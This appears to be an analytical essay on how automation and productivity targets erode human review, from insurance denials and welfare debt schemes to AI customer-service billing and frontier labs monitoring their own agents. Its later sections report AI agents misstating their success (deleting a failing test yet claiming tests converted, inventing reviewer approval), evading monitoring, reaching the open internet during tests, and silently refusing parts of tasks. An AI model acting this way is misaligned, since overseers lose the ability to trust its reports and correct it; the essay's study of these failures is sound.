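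No court has yet ruled on whether the algorithm replaced them. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed several deadlines. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were disputing a new defence, with the expert reports and a decision on whether the case could proceed as a class action still to come.

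Other inquiries have also left the central question open. Texas began its own investigation in October (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). In November UnitedHealth published an audit of its medical policies, which found minor problems in how the company develops them. But the auditors did not examine how staff apply those policies (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*), which is what a target like naviHealth's would affect.

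### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna signed refusals in batches. The insurer's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the treatment and flagged pairs that did not match its list. Doctors then refused the flagged claims, often without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

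Each of those refusals had a doctor's name on it, so none went straight through under the strict definition. All of them would have counted as human-reviewed in a touchless rate, even though the reviewers had almost no opportunity to notice an error. The reporting described savings in labour and payments but did not mention a touchless target.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. That last point is fair, but a patient can still receive the bill. If finding a mismatch only required comparing two codes, a doctor may have had nothing useful to add, and Cigna could have described the refusals as automated and audited a sample instead of presenting them as medical judgements. The 1.2-second figure is evidence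 of how little review took place, but it doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong.

Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue.

### Michigan and Robodebt

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. A federal appeals court described the process in 2019, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. The software searched for discrepancies between what claimants and their employers had reported, and sometimes created them by spreading a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which that person had not worked. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud, even if the questionnaire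 had gone to an online account the claimant no longer used. The state could impose a penalty of four times the disputed benefits and collect it from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed these findings. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, so about 34,000 people or households were accused of fraud without good grounds. Of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented some false accusations, but the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases, so we can't credit the employees with the whole 41-point difference. A wrong finding of fraud also did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

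The agency was replacing an old computer system and wanted to reduce its costs, but it is not known to have had a touchless target. Even a tiny audit should have exposed the 85% error rate, because the chance that five randomly chosen findings would all be correct was less than one in 10,000. After claimants sued in 2015, the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human review. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

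The Australian government sought large budget savings by recovering welfare payments through its Robodebt scheme. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and, when it lacked better information, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the rest of the year would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly reported no income. Staff had previously done more to check such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt it was largely up to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that it had been "neither fair nor legal". By then the government had abandoned the scheme and settled a class action, in which the Federal Court found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion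 from about 433,000 people.

### What the cases show about targets

These cases aren't direct evidence against touchless targets, because no such target appears in any of them. They also don't show how often automation weakens review. They became public because something seemed to have gone wrong, and companies whose automatic decisions are correct rarely face Senate inquiries. American health insurers as a group cut their claims errors after 2011 while software was still deciding most claims.

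The cases do support the more general argument that people neglect what their employer doesn't measure. CVS estimated the cost of wrongful approvals but not of wrongful refusals. If STAT's account is right, naviHealth's staff had a strong reason to agree with the algorithm and no comparable reason to notice when it was wrong. Banning touchless targets would not have changed what CVS measured or the incentives of naviHealth's staff.

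A low touchless rate is also poor evidence of careful review. Laws that require a clinician to decide refusals would have caught automation like Michigan's if they had applied to unemployment benefits, but a company can comply with some of them by having a doctor click to approve refusals in batches. Regulators would learn more from how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they disagree with the software, and whether independent experts agree with a random sample of their refusals. As a modest start, HHS OIG recommended that Medicare collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one. The Medicare agency did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendation.

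## Are AI agents being released from review faster than the evidence allows?

CVS kept human reviewers on its most expensive requests because refusing care saved far more than automation did. A company that uses an AI agent to answer customers usually has no such reason. It pays wages for every conversation an employee takes over, and the agent's vendor may earn nothing from it. Programmers and AI companies are also letting agents work with less review, mostly to save time.

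### Who decides that a customer's problem is solved

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by Fin, its agent that answers customers by chat and email. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a resolution when a customer confirms it, for example by replying "Ok thanks". It also assumes a resolution, and charges the same price, when a customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. This includes customers who left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to an employee.

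Several rules protect the buyer. Intercom normally charges nothing when a customer asks for a person or ignores a clarifying question from Fin. It cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with an employee, so Intercom does not lose money on every handover. A rule that is harder to defend applies to buyers who have Fin collect details from customers who ask for a person. If the customer goes quiet without supplying them, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

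Charging per resolution has an advantage over charging per message, because a vendor whose agent never solves anything should earn nothing, but that advantage depends on what the vendor counts as a resolution. CallSphere, another vendor, says Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 40 million conversations. Suppose a company with that rate has 1,000 conversations, in which 300 customers confirm that Intercom's agent, Fin, helped, 370 leave silently and 330 reach an employee. At $0.99 per resolution, the company pays $663.30 for the first two groups, but the value it received depends on why the 370 left.

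| Silent leavers who had given up | Problems solved | Share of resolutions that solved nothing | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 0% | $0.99 |
| One in five | 596 | 11% | $1.11 |
| Half | 485 | 28% | $1.37 |
| All | 300 | 55% | $2.21 |

The company's dashboard shows 67% in every row.

Suppose the company moves the option to speak to an employee three menus down, and 50 customers who would have found it give up instead. The resolution rate rises to 72% and Intercom earns another $49.50. If an employee costs $6 per conversation, the company saves $300 in wages and is about $250 better off after paying Intercom. Both businesses gain at first, but neither can see from its figures that 50 customers still have a problem and may take their money elsewhere. CallSphere also describes a $1 million guarantee for some large customers, tied to a resolution rate of 65%, which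 gives Intercom another reason to count customers who leave without replying as resolved.

The rule about returning customers corrects some of this, but it covers only people who come back to the same conversation. A customer who has given up on a chat may well phone instead.

### A language model checks the bill

Intercom's competitor Zendesk argues that a conversation that ends is not necessarily a resolution, and that vendors who count it as one are "scaling false success". But Zendesk itself used to count an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if, among other things, an AI check had found the bot's reply relevant, which doesn't establish that the reply helped. Zendesk explained this rule to customers at the time. In May 2024 a customer with 14 support staff complained under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that the company had counted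 about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against an allowance of 210 a month. The customer wanted Zendesk to count a resolution only when somebody clicked to say that the problem was solved.

Zendesk changed the system on May 18, 2026. Robylon (2026), a rival vendor, credits the change with separating conversations that the AI merely "contained" from those whose outcome a second language model has verified. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions. Díaz (2026) explains in *Zendesk AI Review (2026)* that the second model reads the transcript at the end of the 72 hours and decides whether the customer was satisfied.

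This is a better rule than treating silence as success, because a transcript often shows that a customer was unhappy. But if Fin or any other agent gives a plausible wrong answer about a refund deadline, and the customer believes it and leaves, the transcript looks the same as if the answer had been right. No model can tell the two cases apart without checking the refund policy. The vendor also still runs the test that decides its own income. *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, by My AskAI, another rival, makes this complaint about Intercom.

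Díaz points out that the Zendesk release also redefined the automation rate on customers' dashboards. The rate rose while the bills stayed the same, so a support manager with a target for that rate came closer to meeting it without doing anything.

A buyer can settle most of this by contacting 100 randomly chosen customers who left silently. If 20 report that they still had the problem, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%, which is enough to place the company in the second row of the table rather than the third. The estimate could be too high, because people with a grievance may be more willing to answer, or too low, because they may have stopped answering anything the company sends, but it would still be far better than the vendor's figure.

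### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again so that a customer could always reach a person.

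Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller cut much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The bank's union replied that calls were increasing, managers were answering phones and staff were working overtime. In August the bank conceded that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant, and said the employees could stay.

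Both companies had a figure for how much work the software took on. Klarna's two-thirds resembles a touchless rate and could not have shown that quality was falling. Commonwealth Bank's mistake was more basic, since the work it expected to disappear was apparently still arriving. In both cases, a large firm with plenty of data made staffing decisions before it knew what customers were getting, though two reversals are too few to show that companies generally automate customer service too quickly.

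### Programmers who stop approving each step

In its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic argues that users give its agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. The company analysed millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions in which users could keep the permission prompts or turn them off.

New users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary from CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, defines new users as those with fewer than 50 sessions and puts the experienced end at 750 or more. Interruptions rose too. People with about ten sessions behind them stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the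 user's messages.)

This can be read as a loss of review, since the share of sessions in which nobody approves anything has doubled. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* offers a more favourable reading, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks unusual. Senior engineers supervise capable juniors in much the same way.

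The increase in interruptions is weaker support for the favourable reading than it seems. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when prompted. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so some refusals will become interruptions even if the user pays no more attention than before. People also interrupt because they have thought of something to add or have lost patience. Like the 93% approval rate discussed earlier, an interruption rate of 9% doesn't show how many of the other turns should have been stopped. The study also may not have observed the same people changing their habits, since somebody who reaches 750 sessions presumably liked working with the agent from the start.

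However, the approval prompts may have provided little protection. When Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands in them, paid testers refused only 13.6% of those commands. A programmer who gives up such prompts but watches the work more closely might be no less protected.

Watching an agent work, like auditing, suits mistakes that are easy to undo. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, a user who notices at minute eight can stop it and restore the old version. Irreversible commands need a check beforehand, from either a person or another program, because a command that deletes a customer database may finish before the user has read it. The length of a turn also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, and hardly changed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*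 reports that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, though only one turn in a thousand lasted that long.

Anthropic's claim that models can handle more freedom also depends on how often they must succeed. The study compares its own figures with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that a model could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person five hours. A 50% chance of saving five hours is very attractive to somebody who reviews the result, but if results were released unread, about half of them would be wrong. The estimate shows that people could usefully hand over longer tasks, but it has little bearing on whether they could stop checking the results.

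Newer models are much more capable than the ones in the study, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. Future increases in automatic approval will partly reflect that default, so they will be an even less reliable sign of users' trust.

### Fifty transcripts a week

The companies that build AI agents also use them to write code, run experiments and develop new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the results.

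Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI systems and tests the software that monitors them, estimate how much of AI agents' activity reaches a human safety reviewer. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read about one in every one to two million.

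The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same number and explains that an automated second stage first removes false alarms. For the flag rate, Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public be able to track how well people oversee the company's agents. Their estimate for OpenAI is less direct. They infer from the company's account of its monitoring in March that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review. They also put the share at both companies below 0.01%, a cautious upper limit about a hundred times their estimate for Anthropic.

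The 50 are only the transcripts that specialists read for signs of dangerous behaviour. Engineers still read much of the code that agents produce, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

That bottleneck explains most of the pressure. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of programming and 20 hours of review. If agents cut the programming to eight hours, the project takes 28 hours, and review is 71% of it. Halving the review would then shorten the project by more than a third (from 28 hours to 18), compared with a tenth (from 100 hours to 90) before agents. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. As one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit the overall speed more. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.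 They attribute the decline in human review to this delay and to competition between companies. They describe no target for the share of work that goes unread, but a company that wants to go faster has a reason to cut review even without one.

### What automated monitors can and cannot replace

Reading 50 transcripts a week may be enough if the software that chooses them works well. People could not do the searching alone. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search that found four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. At 50 a week, people would take about 185,000 years to read all 481 million transcripts. If each of the four tests left one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

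But someone has to decide to search. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's inference, but the dates support it.

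OpenAI has disclosed a case in which monitoring was much quicker. One of its agents found a way to contact an outside chatbot, and the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. Stopping the agent then took two and a half hours, much longer than detection and the wait for a reviewer combined. Pistillo and colleagues worry about what would happen if many flags arrived together. Reading a backlog of 5,000 flags at 50 a week would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster or how much they would then miss.

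The evidence is weakest on the steps between a flag and a human decision. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers by planting failures in real agent transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who then review the flags, and they quote Anthropic's admission that it did not extensively evaluate either the automated summaries its reviewers rely on or the human review itself. The 50 transcripts cannot substitute for such a test, because the software chose them and set aside the other 99,950 flags.

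Other industries test this routinely. American airport security projects fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays while they work and records how many they notice. Medical laboratories must analyse samples with known results alongside patients' samples. An AI company could plant a harmful code change among its agents' work and see whether a human reviewer or automated monitor stops it. Until Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results of such a test, they are releasing agents' work from human review faster than the public evidence allows, even if their monitors are very good.

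Anthropic has shown that it will slow down for a known problem and does not judge itself only by speed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after the incidents of 2026 while it built a new classifier. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. Most of the training has resumed, but some remains on hold until it has been manually reviewed.

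### Whether agents know when to ask

Reduced human review would be less of a concern if agents reliably referred the cases they could not handle to people. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, but an agent that asks many questions can still fail to ask about what it has got wrong.

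The AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares models, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

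To see the effect on a touchless rate, suppose four agents each receive 1,000 claims. Each settles 900 correctly and should escalate the other 100, but instead guesses on some of those 100 at one of these four rates.

| Share of unanswerable cases guessed | Wrong decisions released | Cases escalated | Touchless rate | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 96 | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 11% | 11 | 89 | 91.1% | 1.2% |
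| 50% | 50 | 50 | 95.0% | 5.3% |
| 59% | 59 | 41 | 95.9% | 6.2% |

All four agents are equally good at settling claims, and the one that guesses most has the highest touchless rate. A company with a 95% target would reject the two that make the fewest wrong decisions. It would probably also call the other two more capable, since they finish more work without help.

The comparison is unfair to a model that knows more, because it will have fewer cases to guess on. But an agent that guesses 59% of the time when it is stuck would need to be stuck on only seven claims in 1,000 to release as few errors as one that is stuck on 100 and guesses on 4% of them. Claims work also differs from a factual quiz, because the agent has documents in front of it and its developers can add rules that stop it when one is missing. In a well-built system, the rates may be much lower and the models may rank differently.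 Anyone choosing a model for unreviewed work should measure its guessing rate on their own cases, for example by removing a necessary document from 100 finished claims and counting how often the agent notices.

An agent may also have the relevant information and leave it out of its report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent that had to update a set of tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary it ticked off the integration tests as converted. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

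A 2% rate of untrustworthy reports is not high for a user who reads the code afterwards. It is more serious where people read only the agent's summary, or where one agent's approval has replaced a person's. In 1,000 released tasks, about 20 reports would be untrustworthy, and they would look much like the other 980. A team that counts a task as finished when the agent reports it finished would include all 20 in its touchless rate.

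Agents can also leave work undone without anyone noticing. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of a task, and that the people running them learned of it only from a manual review three days later. The refusals may have been justified, but the agents did not escalate them, so the work appeared to be progressing until the review.
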